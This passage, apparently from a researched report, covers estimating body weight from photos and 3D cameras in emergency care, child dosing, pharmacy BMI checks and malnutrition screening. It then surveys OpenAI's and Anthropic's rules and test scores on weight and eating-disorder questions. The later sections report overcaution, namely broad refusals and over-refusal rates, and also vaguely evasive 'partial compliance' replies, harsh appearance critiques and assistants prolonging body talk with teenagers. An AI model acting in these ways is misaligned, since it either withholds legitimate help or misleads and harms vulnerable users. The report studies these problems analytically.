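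This is where a camera could help, though the successful systems don't use ordinary photos. They use depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point on the body and so remove the problem of scale. Sonar, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *3D Camera-Based Body Weight Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Care Settings*, hung one about two metres above a couch. Their software removes the couch from the image, divides the body into about 100 slices and adds up the slices:

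volume = sum of (area of each slice × its thickness)

If there are 100 slices, each 1.7 cm thick, with an average area of 466 cm², the volume is 79.2 litres. At a density of 1.01 kg per litre, the patient weighs 80 kg. A neural network trained on 1,200 scans refines this calculation using the slice areas and the patient's age and sex.

In a pilot study with volunteers, the average error was 3.1 kg, and 87% of the estimates were within 10% of the person's actual weight. Sonar and colleagues compare that 87% with 61% for staff guesses and 68% for measuring tapes, but those figures come from earlier studies of other people. The estimates were less accurate when the camera was far from its intended position, which could easily happen in an ambulance.

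*Total body weight estimation by 3D camera systems*, by Wells, Goldstein and colleagues, reviews 14 studies. In its meta-analysis, depth cameras scored 88.8%, practically the same as patients' own estimates. But in the three studies that compared the two directly, the patients' estimates were more accurate every time. The cameras were more accurate than staff guesses in all four studies that compared them. It therefore makes sense to ask the patient first and use the camera if there is no answer.

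None of those 14 studies properly tested a finished system on an outside group of patients, or used one while treating a real emergency. Many of the participants were lying still for a CT or MRI scan. In a German study of 148 MRI patients, 85.1% of estimates were within 10% of the patient's actual weight and 95.9% were within 20%. Without a blanket over the patient, these figures rose to 93.8% and 100%. In an American study, the average error was 9.2% for underweight patients and 4.6% for obese ones, although only seven patients were underweight.

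Wells led both reviews and is a co-author of Sonar's paper, so a trial by another group would be welcome. Tundra Space's *Machine Learning and 3D Image-based Modeling* lists a planned trial comparing camera estimates with standard care in 320 emergency patients. The trial was due to run from June 2026 to September 2027. It will record the accuracy of drug doses and the harm from medicines, which matter more than the accuracy of the weights.

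### Children in an emergency

Many emergency teams estimate a child's weight with the Broselow tape, which they lay alongside the child to read off a typical weight for that length. Because the tape doesn't account for build, it substantially overestimates the weight of underweight children and underestimates that of obese ones, according to *An algorithm to improve the accuracy of emergency weight estimation*. A parent who has seen the child weighed recently is a better source.

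Researchers have compared two phone apps with the tape. Choi, Nah and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Application for Pediatric Weight Estimation*, tested one, PAICam, on 1,335 children at a Korean hospital. The other is Weighing Cam, the children's app in the review by Porterfield and colleagues.

| Method | Source | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
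| Accepted standard | | 70% | 95% |
| PAICam | Choi and colleagues | 51.2% | 77.7% |
| Broselow tape, same children | Choi and colleagues | 52.6% | 79.1% |
| Weighing Cam | Porterfield and colleagues | 69.2% | 92.5% |
| Broselow tape, same children | Porterfield and colleagues | 58.9% | 88.7% |

Choi and colleagues correctly conclude that their app is comparable to the tape, but neither came close to the standard. *The accuracy of emergency weight estimation systems in children* had already found in a meta-analysis that tapes based only on length aren't accurate enough. Weighing Cam did better but narrowly missed the standard.

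PAICam also relies on the user for the hardest judgement. The app locates 17 points on the child's body, such as the shoulders and knees, and uses the distances between them, but before taking the picture, the user has to enter the child's age and sex and choose "thin", "normal" or "overweight" by eye. The app's selling point is that the child doesn't need to lie flat, yet the children in the test lay fully stretched out. The researchers also excluded children who needed an emergency procedure, who are the patients the app is meant for.

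Weight estimates from ordinary photos of adults may come close to the accepted standard. Digital Scale, the estimator trained on photos from a weight-loss programme, has an average error of 7.9% when the person's height is known. If its errors follow a bell curve, about 69% of its estimates would be within 10% of the true weight and 96% within 20%, which almost exactly matches the standard. On unfamiliar photos, its average error was 13.4%, which would lower those shares to about 45% and 77%. Those photos showed people standing and facing the camera, which a patient with a stroke can't do.

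A general assistant has no published accuracy figures of this kind, no depth camera and no fixed viewpoint. A relative who remembers the patient's weight is more likely to be right.

### Children's medicines at home

A parent with a feverish toddler has a similar problem but more time. Many children's medicines come with a chart that gives doses by weight, and a parent who doesn't know their child's weight might well send an assistant a photo.

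Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), the instructions this model receives before each conversation in Claude's apps, cover this situation without mentioning photos. In the 9 November version, the relevant rule applies when someone says explicitly that a medicine is for a child, unless they are a health professional asking for work. If they have given neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. If a doctor prescribed the medicine, the dose on the prescription label takes priority.

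For other medicines, Claude should search the web for the product's label, check it against an official copy and report the dose for a child of that age and weight. If it can't find the label, it should direct the parent to the dosing chart on the package, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a number from memory. If the label gives no dose for a child that young or light, Claude should say so and refer the parent to a doctor or pharmacist.

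Anthropic's reason is that a small error can cause real harm to infants and toddlers. A photo estimate would introduce a large error at the first step of an otherwise careful procedure. PAICam was off by 12.4% on average, or about 1.2 kg for a 10 kg child, even though a trained user judged the child's build.

A parent can instead weigh the child in about a minute by stepping on a bathroom scale alone and then again while holding the child. If the scale shows 68.4 kg and then 79.1 kg, the child weighs 10.7 kg. An assistant that explains this helps the parent more than one that guesses. The published rule describes what Anthropic wants Claude to do, but it doesn't show how reliably Claude does it.

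### Weight-loss drugs from an online pharmacy

Someone seeking a prescription remotely may have a reason to mislead. The main weight-loss injections in Britain are for adults with a BMI of at least 30, or at least 27 if they also have a weight-related illness. Someone below the threshold can enter a higher weight or send a picture of a larger body.

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, tightened its rules in February 2025. It classed weight-loss medicines as high-risk and told prescribers to verify the patient's weight, height or BMI independently, Chemist+Druggist reported in *New online pharmacy regs 'effective immediately' amid weight loss risks*. GPhC's *Providing weight management services FAQs* explains that "independently" means by some means other than the patient's own statement. A phone call isn't enough, but the prescriber can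 use a video consultation, see the patient in person, look at clinical records or contact another provider, such as the patient's family doctor.

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) says a photo or pre-recorded video is not enough by itself to verify a person's weight, because weight is hard to confirm from a picture, particularly for someone with a BMI between 25 and 30, and because the person could have edited the file.

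The figures for Digital Scale support the first reason. Its average error is 2.56 BMI points. If its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true value, a person with a BMI of 28 would get an estimate of 30 or more about 27% of the time, and a person with a BMI of 32, who qualifies, would get an estimate below 30 equally often. Shrinkage would make this worse by pushing slim applicants' estimates up towards the threshold.

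The evidence on editing is thinner. 3DLOOK, a company that sells body-scanning software to pharmacies, says some UK pharmacy teams have described altered photos as a recurring problem. In March 2026 its chief executive, Katerina Galich, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for pictures of herself 27 kg heavier. ChatGPT widened her body and kept her face, while Gemini produced a more believable body but changed her face. Each picture took seconds. The company stands to gain if pharmacies worry about altered photos, but anyone can repeat the experiment. Galich didn't test whether a pharmacy would accept the pictures.

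3DLOOK takes the photos live within the pharmacy's own ordering process, which prevents anyone from uploading an old or edited file but doesn't reduce the error in the weight estimate. The GPhC's examples of independent verification don't include such a scan, and it's hard to see why a pharmacy would choose one over watching the patient step on a scale during a video call.

Photo checks can also go wrong in other ways. *Weight management medicines and services* (2026), by the regulator GPhC, covers 1,307 complaints and reports from 2024 and 2025, 11% of which concerned BMI checks. Some described people with a history of eating disorders getting weight-loss drugs without a proper check. Others said that pharmacies had asked for photos in tight clothes or underwear and told customers that the GPhC required them, which it does not. Some pharmacies reportedly refused to accept a wheelchair user's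 weight from a hoist scale, though this is a far better measurement than any photo. The GPhC analysed the reports as first submitted, without checking how the investigations ended, so they are a poor guide to how common these problems are.

A prescriber who asked a general assistant to judge BMI from an uploaded picture would have both of the GPhC's problems at once.

### Insulin resistance

Google's PhotoScan, the research system that estimates body fat from a front and a side photo, has a more ambitious purpose. Zhou and Metwally used it to look for insulin resistance, a condition in which the body responds poorly to insulin, often years before type 2 diabetes. The usual research measure comes from a blood sample taken after a fast:

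HOMA-IR = glucose (mmol/L) × insulin (µU/mL) ÷ 22.5

A person with a glucose level of 5.5 and an insulin level of 12 scores 2.93, which is above the 2.9 cutoff Zhou and Metwally use for insulin resistance.

Researchers tested whether photos could help predict insulin resistance in 132 people from a 30-week study in San Francisco, all of whom had blood tests, DXA scans and photos. A model called PhotoScan first estimated each person's body fat, the ratio of trunk fat to hip and thigh fat, and the ratio of fat around the organs to fat under the skin. A second model then combined these estimates with basic facts such as age, sex and BMI to predict who was insulin resistant.

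The reported score, the AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with insulin resistance a higher risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Basic facts only | 0.692 |
| Basic facts and PhotoScan | 0.760 |
| Basic facts and DXA | 0.773 |

The photos provided most of the improvement that a DXA scan did. A smartwatch that measures body fat with a weak electric current provided none, apparently because where the fat is matters more than how much there is. Photos have an advantage over a scale because they show how fat is distributed.

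But a model that scores 0.760 still ranks about one pair in four the wrong way round. With only 132 people, each score could also be off by nearly 0.1, although comparisons between the models are more precise because they all used the same people. Google tested PhotoScan's fat estimates on a group it hadn't used for training, but it trained and tested the second model within the group of 132, repeatedly holding some people back for testing. Zhou and Metwally list tape measurements among the inputs they tried, but their post gives no results for them. Those results would have been useful because measuring the waist with a tape is the cheapest alternative.

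The alternative is the blood test, so the photo could at most help decide who should have one. Many errors are acceptable for that purpose if false alarms lead only to a blood test and nobody treats a low score as an all-clear. PhotoScan also needs the user's height and weight, and Google calls it a research prototype. An assistant looking at the same two photos would have none of PhotoScan's training on DXA scans, so any remark it made about the user's metabolic health would be a guess based on their figure.

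### Child malnutrition

Health workers who screen for malnutrition may need to examine hundreds of children in places without reliable scales. A phone would be easy to carry, and Marisetty and colleagues propose their single-photo system for this purpose. Its average errors were 4.7 cm in height and 5.3 kg in weight, while a one-year-old typically weighs 9 or 10 kg. The weight error would presumably be smaller for small children, but it would have to be far smaller for the system to be useful in screening. At a length of 75 cm, a boy of typical weight is only about 2 kg heavier than one who is severely wasted, so even a 10% error would be about half that difference.

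The direction of the error matters even more. Shrinkage makes thin children look better nourished than they are, and the screening is supposed to find those children. Severe malnutrition can also cause swelling, which makes a starving child look fuller in a photo.

Marisetty and colleagues also describe Child Growth Monitor, an app that uses the infrared sensors in some phones to measure a child's height and volume in three dimensions. This solves the problem of scale but requires one of those phones. Health workers already have a very cheap tool, a strip of tape that goes around the upper arm. In children from six months to five years old, a reading below 11.5 cm indicates severe acute malnutrition. A photo-based tool would have to find more of these children than the tape does, which can't be determined from its average error in kilograms.

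### Tracking change

A tool that gets someone's weight wrong may still be useful for following it. Suppose that each estimate consists of the true value, a constant error that comes from the person's build, and a random error that differs each time. Subtracting the first estimate from the second removes the constant error:

estimated change = true change + (second random error − first random error)

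The combined random error of two estimates is typically √2, or about 1.4, times that of one. This increase is worth accepting if the constant error is the bigger problem, as it was in the phone scans by Tinsley and colleagues. Such a system might well detect a real change of two or three percentage points of body fat. Over several months, though, clothes, light and distance would vary more than they do between two scans in a laboratory.

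Body shape is the best thing to track with photos, because a scale can't show whether someone has lost fat or muscle. Porterfield and colleagues cite a study that used three-dimensional body scans to follow patients after weight-loss surgery and found that the scans measured changes in shape accurately.

A scale is usually the better way to measure weight, including when a treatment decision depends on how much it has changed. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* reports that NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, recommends a loss of at least 5% after 12 weeks on the full dose as a threshold for continuing a weight-loss drug. For a patient who started at 100 kg, the prescriber has to distinguish a loss of 4 kg from one of 6 kg, which is easy with a bathroom scale but almost certainly impossible from a photo.

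The GPhC does say that a photo or video may be acceptable for a repeat prescription if the prescriber verified the starting weight by other means and somebody checks the patient's progress periodically. The picture then only has to be consistent with a known weight, which is a much easier test than estimating weight from the picture alone.

An assistant is poorly suited to tracking weight changes, because its random error may be large. Suppose its estimates of the same person vary between chats with a standard deviation of 3 kg. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 4.2 kg, so a person who lost 4 kg between them would get a higher second estimate about one time in six.

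### When the software is a medical device

Whether the law treats such software as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for and much less on how it works.

US law defines a medical device as a product intended, among other things, to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment, but not general-purpose or well-being software. Great Britain uses an older European definition that also depends on the intended medical purpose, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

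A camera sold to calculate stroke patients' doses would therefore almost certainly be a medical device in all three places. So would PhotoScan, if Google sold it as a test for insulin resistance. An app that uses much the same method to show gym members their body fat usually would not be. Pharmacy scans are harder to classify. 3DLOOK says its scans don't provide diagnoses or replace medical evaluations, but it also markets them as evidence for prescribing decisions. A disclaimer doesn't necessarily outweigh the uses a company promotes in its marketing.

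A general assistant usually falls outside medical device rules because its maker offers it for general use rather than a specific medical purpose. That could change if a company advertised a feature for estimating patients' BMI. For now, a user can base a medical decision on a chat reply that no device regulator has examined.

The maker of a medical device needs evidence that it works for its stated use. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally also needs an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale. To meet these requirements, the maker has to say whom the tool is for, how to take the picture and how large the errors are. A hospital can then decide whether an 87% chance of being within 10% of the true weight is good enough for a particular drug, but an assistant's estimate of "about 70 kg" comes with no such figure.

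A medical service also has duties after it obtains the number. GPhC's *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) expects the prescriber to obtain consent, make sure the patient is capable of giving it, and choose a form of consultation that lets both sides ask questions. The pharmacy has to record the prescriber's reasons for supplying or refusing a medicine and the plan for monitoring the patient. Privacy law adds further duties for the photos. If the prescriber can't verify the patient's weight, the patient should see someone who can assess them properly. An assistant can also suggest a pharmacist or a blood test, but it usually can't find out whether the user followed the suggestion.

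## What do AI companies' rules say today?

Device regulators usually don't examine what a general assistant tells people about their weight, so the main limits on its replies come from the company that makes it. The company's written rules describe how it wants the assistant to reply, and test scores measure how often a model met the company's standard on prompts the company chose. The replies users get can differ from what the rules and scores suggest.

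The most relevant rules concern eating disorders. Anthropic tells Claude not to give diet or exercise numbers to someone who shows signs of disordered eating, and OpenAI has extra protections for teenagers. These rules mostly don't cover an adult who uploads a photo and asks "How much do I weigh?" without mentioning any illness.

### OpenAI's refusals in 2023

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks and test results. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images and describes how the company then wanted the model to handle questions about people in photos.

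The central idea is the "ungrounded inference", a conclusion that neither the image nor the user's text justifies. OpenAI's examples include answers to "what job does she have?" and "who is more dangerous?" Before the release, outside experts testing an early version of the model for faults asked it to advise a woman in a picture. Its answer focused on her weight and on body positivity. The woman was computer-generated, but the model would presumably have responded to a real user's photo in the same way.

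OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences. It collected such requests from the red teamers, had people review them, and added them to the training data. If a user uploaded a photo and asked about the person's personality type, OpenAI wanted the model to reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

A weight estimate only partly fits the definition. A photo with no scale can't justify "70 kg", but it can justify a judgement about build, and a user who types in their height supplies much of the missing information. OpenAI also had the model refuse requests about sensitive traits, such as age and race. Weight is similar to age in that people can roughly estimate it by eye but often get it wrong. OpenAI didn't name weight under either heading, so it isn't clear that the rule covered users who asked about their own weight.

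The card gives these results from OpenAI's internal tests:

| | Ungrounded inference | Illicit advice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused after training | 100% | 97.2% |
| Refusals in the right style, before | 7.5% | 44.4% |
| Refusals in the right style, after | 50% | 72.2% |

The "right style" was short and concise, so half of the refusals to make ungrounded inferences still didn't meet OpenAI's standard. The 100% score is also less impressive than it looks, because the test consisted of requests the model was supposed to refuse. A model that refused every question about a person would have got the same score. OpenAI gave no figure for over-refusal (declining requests that would have been safe and useful to answer). Elsewhere in the card, it calls its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

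Blind users had already told OpenAI what they could miss because of such refusals. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with low vision, was testing an app based on the model. By September 2023 it had 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what other people looked like, or what they themselves looked like, which a sighted person can check in a mirror. OpenAI was working on a way for the app to describe people without identifying them by name.

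OpenAI called its refusals a "conservative approach" and hoped the model might later answer questions about people "in low-risk contexts". It didn't say whether those contexts would include users asking about their own bodies.

### From refusing to "safe completion"

OpenAI, which publishes its intended model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec, has since moved away from short refusals in general. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update replaced the old refusal style with "safe completion", which is meant to make replies near a safety limit more helpful and more open about the limit. For a weight question, a safe completion could be a hedged range or a deflection, and the notes don't recommend either.

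The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists five levels:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set and which can vary with things like the user's age.
3. Instructions from the developer of an app that uses the model.
4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which the context alone can override.

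If an adult writes, "Just give me a number," the model should do so unless a higher-level instruction conflicts with the request. For example, if a fitness app's developer has told the model never to estimate weight, the model should follow the developer's instruction. A rule's effect therefore depends on its level as well as its wording. A user who asks for a single number can override "state the uncertainty" if it is a guideline, but not if it is a root rule.

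OpenAI's general principles give reasons both for and against estimating weight from photos, because the company wants to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible but also to minimise harm. It gives a wrong medicine dose as an example of an "execution error", where the model understands the task but gets it wrong. Its remedies for such errors include expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to decide for themselves. A wrong weight estimate is the same sort of error, though usually with milder consequences.

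The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes seem relevant when a user sends a photo and writes, "I'm about 60 kg, right?" The assistant can't check this from the photo, so it would be accepting an unsupported premise if it agreed, and overstating what a photo can show if it replied, "No, about 70 kg."

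None of this is a specific rule about bodies. OpenAI's notes on the four Model Spec updates from September 2025 to August 2026 don't mention estimating an adult's weight, judging an adult's appearance or inferring sensitive traits from a photo. But the notes are only summaries, and OpenAI says the public Model Spec may leave out some details and its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

OpenAI's usage policies are a separate set of rules for what users and developers may do with its products. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that these policies prohibit promoting eating disorders. An ordinary weight estimate doesn't do that, so the prohibition would matter only if the user wanted encouragement to starve or the reply praised dangerous thinness.

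OpenAI now also tests whether its models refuse harmless requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". OpenAI hoped for roughly this relaxation in 2023, but the result covers many topics and doesn't show whether the model is more willing to estimate someone's weight.

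### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI has more specific rules for users aged 13 to 17, which it added to the Model Spec in December 2025 after showing a draft to the American Psychological Association and other experts. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect.

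The same announcement lists body image and disordered eating among the areas where the model should take extra care. A teenager who asks "Do I look too big?" is clearly asking about body image. "How much do I weigh?" is harder to classify, because it could come from someone filling in a form for a sports club. The announcement promises stronger guardrails and safer alternatives when a conversation becomes risky, but it doesn't explain how these would apply to a weight estimate.

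These protections depend on knowing the user's age. In December 2025 OpenAI was beginning to introduce a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT is supposed to use the teen settings and let adults prove their age. Since August 2026 the teen settings have been a separate version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that people get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. If the system mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, ChatGPT could therefore answer questions about their weight as it would for an adult.

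In the teen version of ChatGPT, parents who have linked their account to their child's can get notifications related to eating disorders in limited situations. The teen version also reminds users not to share private or sensitive images. This reminder appears to be about privacy rather than body image, since OpenAI's illustration of it shows a photo of handwritten maths notes.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the teen version treats extreme beauty standards and unhealthy dieting more cautiously, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee that every reply will be appropriate.

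ChatGPT may not always need a photo to get a teenager's weight. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, eligible teenagers in the United States can connect Apple Health and some medical records, unless a parent turns this off. If these contain a recent weight, it will be much more accurate than an estimate from a photo, but it may do just as much harm to a teenager with an eating disorder.

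OpenAI has also published teen safety policies that other developers can use. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces six, including one called "Harmful body ideals and behaviors". The policies work with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that labels content according to a policy the developer gives it. The developer then decides whether to block the content, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. The model is based on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which handle only text, so it could check a user's question and the assistant's reply but not the photo.

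Neither the announcement nor the overview in OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* defines a harmful body ideal or mentions ratings or weight estimates, though the title of the policy on body ideals would suit a ban on rating bodies. A developer who wants to block estimates such as "about 70 kg" can add that to the policy, and OpenAI encourages such changes. OpenAI describes the six policies as a starting point and says they don't reflect all of its internal rules, so they are weak evidence of what ChatGPT will do.

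OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, contains the company's first published test scores for teen safety. A score of 1 would mean every reply met the standard.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
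| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |

Both models did worst on eating disorders, and even the newer one fell short in about one case in five. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so ordinary conversations should go wrong much less often. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the models, although the eating disorder score rose from 0.635 to 0.808. If that includes these scores, the test was probably small, since a gap of that size would normally be significant with about 50 separate conversations per model.

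In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, and that eating disorders was among the categories that improved most. OpenAI had added new teen-safety training on eating disorders and "body-image risks" to post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run.

The August card also includes a test with images, but it covers only hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. A model could get a perfect score on it and still tell a 15-year-old that she looks about 10 kg heavier than she is.

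### Anthropic's rule against numbers

Anthropic's rule is more concrete and doesn't depend on age. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise, with "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans". Anthropic added the rule in April 2026 to the instructions that Claude receives before each conversation in its apps, and the instructions for Claude Opus 4.8 dated 9 November still contain it.

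The rule applies to the rest of the conversation. If someone mentions making themselves sick after meals and later asks for a running plan, Claude shouldn't provide one with distances and times. Even to help, Claude shouldn't offer a healthier calorie target or use figures to explain how dangerous a diet is. Anthropic says such details could trigger or encourage disordered tendencies.

Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a weight estimate, because "You look about 46 kg" describes a body and gives no guidance on food or exercise. But Anthropic's reason for the rule does apply, since a number like that can easily become a target. Anthropic also reports in its system card for Opus 4.8 that the model calculated BMI less often than Opus 4.7 did after a user disclosed disordered eating. Anthropic was evidently watching for numbers about the body as well as food, which supports the broader reading.

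The bigger gap is that the rule needs a sign of disordered eating. A full-length photo with a five-word question may contain none that Claude can recognise, and then the more general instructions apply. Most of these favour an answer:

- Claude should help by default and decline only if there is a concrete, specific risk of serious harm.
- It should try to answer an ambiguous question before asking for clarification.
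- It should keep caveats brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer.

These instructions are sensible for most questions but poorly suited to this one. It would be better to ask for the user's height before giving an estimate than afterwards, and Anthropic does have Claude ask questions before giving doses of children's medicines. If an estimate could easily be 10 kg off, saying so is a large part of the answer.

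Other instructions call for more care. In ambiguous cases, Claude should try to make sure the person is happy and approaching things in a healthy way. It should also avoid encouraging harsh self-criticism, even on request, which would rule out some of the "rate me really harshly" replies that worry therapists. But Claude must not diagnose users or make claims about their mental state. It can mention that questions about weight are sometimes hard for people and offer help, but it shouldn't tell someone they seem to have an eating disorder.

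Claude also shouldn't explain its behaviour by pointing to its instructions. If a user asks why it won't give a number, it should give the actual reason, such as the harm a number can do. If the user wants support, Anthropic has Claude suggest the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, because the National Eating Disorders Association has permanently closed its own.

The Opus 4.8 card gives test results for disordered eating with and without the instructions used on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for Claude:

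| | No instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to risky prompts | 97.99% | 99.80% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.06% | 0.21% |

Out of 10,000 risky prompts, the model would give about 201 harmful replies without the claude.ai instructions and about 20 with them. Out of 10,000 harmless requests, it would refuse 6 without the instructions and 21 with them. That looks like a good trade if the test prompts resemble real conversations. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the rule against numbers, because the instructions contain many other rules.

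The scores are much higher than those from OpenAI's teen test, but they don't show that Claude is safer, because each company wrote its own prompts and set its own pass marks. OpenAI also picked cases that were difficult for its models and judged the replies by standards for teenagers. The section on disordered eating in Anthropic's card gives no separate result for photos.

Both columns matter because many people use Claude outside Anthropic's own apps. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the published instructions cover claude.ai and the mobile apps but not two other Anthropic products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code, and he would like to see the instructions for those too (Willison, 2026). A company that builds a diet app on Claude writes its own instructions, which may not mention eating disorders.

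Opus 4.8 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes that model as an upgrade, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have followed. One model's instructions and test scores don't automatically apply to the next.

### What users actually see

These rules don't bind Google, Meta or xAI, whose assistants may treat the same photo differently. Courts can also force changes. TechRepublic reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

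There is some evidence of how assistants have replied to pictures of people, but none comes from a systematic test of weight questions. The early version of GPT-4V brought up a woman's weight in reply to a general request for advice. In the somatotype study, GPT-4 didn't refuse to classify people's physiques, at least in a research setting. By 2025, ChatGPT was giving the women interviewed by the Washington Post detailed criticism of their looks, and a customised version was scoring people's attractiveness.

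Much of this doesn't break the 2023 rule. Advice about a haircut can rest on what the photo shows, so it isn't an ungrounded inference. But the examples suggest that anyone who expects a flat refusal today is relying on an old document.

Gallagher warns parents that once a user brings up appearance, AI systems tend to keep the conversation going and discuss bodies in detail. That fits an assistant whose maker wants it to help by default. But Gallagher is describing AI systems in general and doesn't report how often any particular assistant does this.

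To test current assistants, researchers could give each one the same photos and question, then count how many replies are direct estimates, hedged ranges, refusals or deflections. They would need to use adult and teen accounts, in both the companies' own apps and other developers' apps, because the rules differ by account type and app. They should also send some of the photos with a remark such as "I've been skipping meals" to see whether Claude then stops giving estimates, as Anthropic's rule implies it would.

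## What happens when an assistant refuses or deflects?

An assistant that withholds a number still has to reply, and the user will read something into that reply. Suppose someone uploads a full-length photo and asks, "How much do I weigh?" Here are three replies that contain no estimate:

- Bare refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."
- Explained refusal: "I don't estimate anyone's weight from photos. A photo has no scale, so my guess could easily be 10 kg out, and a wrong number can upset people. This has nothing to do with how you look."
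- Deflection: "I don't estimate weight from photos, because I could easily be 10 kg out. What do you need the number for? If it's for a form or a medicine, a bathroom scale is much more reliable. If it's for buying clothes, a tape measure is more use, and I can explain where to measure."

The bare refusal is the wording that OpenAI wanted in 2023 when someone uploaded a photo and asked about the person's personality.

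| | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | None | The user learns why a photo is a poor guide | The user learns how to get a reliable figure |
| Honesty | Unclear, since "can't" may mean "unable" or "not allowed" | High, if these are the real reasons | High, if it openly declines to estimate |
| Risk to a vulnerable user | The user may feel judged or rejected | Lower, though the warning may cause worry | Lower, unless the user is trying to avoid scales |
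| Likely next step | Rephrase the question or try another app | Accept the reason, argue or try another app | State the purpose or take a measurement |

These entries are partly guesswork, because no one seems to have studied refusals or deflections given to people who uploaded photos of themselves. Researchers have studied refusals on other subjects.

### How people rate refusals

People tend to be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health and law. Each question came with an AI reply that was correct, wrong or a refusal, and participants rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5. They rated correct answers highest, wrong answers next and refusals lowest, even though they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate.

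An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2, close to the lowest possible rating. Giving some participants a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 among those who got two refusals, but only to 1.4 among those who got four. The smaller increase could be due to chance.

Most users probably ask about their weight rarely, so explaining a refusal should help them. Someone who checks compulsively will get repeated refusals, and the explanation may do little for them even though they need it most.

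Participants also rated answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never did. People who strongly dislike uncertainty gave refusing systems lower overall ratings and were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Presumably, these users would be the most annoyed by a refusal and the most easily misled by an estimate such as "about 70 kg".

User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a reply is good for the user. A person with anorexia may be very satisfied with a weight estimate that encourages them to eat less. If a company trained an assistant to maximise satisfaction ratings, the assistant would learn to guess users' weight.

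*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared different styles of refusal. Its 480 participants received a harmless or malicious reason for asking a question, then rated a ready-made reply. They liked full answers best, whatever the reason for asking. Flat refusals scored lowest on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Refusals that suggested a related topic scored somewhat better, and those that gave a reason scored slightly better still, especially on openness.

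The best-rated alternative to a full answer was "partial compliance", which reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague reply that never mentions refusing. For a weight question, such a reply might be "Weight depends on height, muscle and build, so people of a similar size can differ quite a lot." The user could easily think the assistant had tried to answer, which makes partial compliance the least honest of the alternatives.

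According to linguists, refusals sting because they threaten a person's "face", the self-image they want others to accept, so people usually soften them with an apology or an excuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, looked for such softening in 16 AI models' replies to 200 harmful requests. Of the refusals, 70% gave a moral reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's rules and 1% claimed inability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to 4% or less.

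A moral tone may suit a refusal to help with a violent crime, but it would shame someone who asked an innocent question about their own weight. The models that Li and colleagues studied didn't always adjust their tone to the subject. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented it as wrong. The study examined only the models' replies, so it doesn't show how users would have felt.

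### The case for refusing

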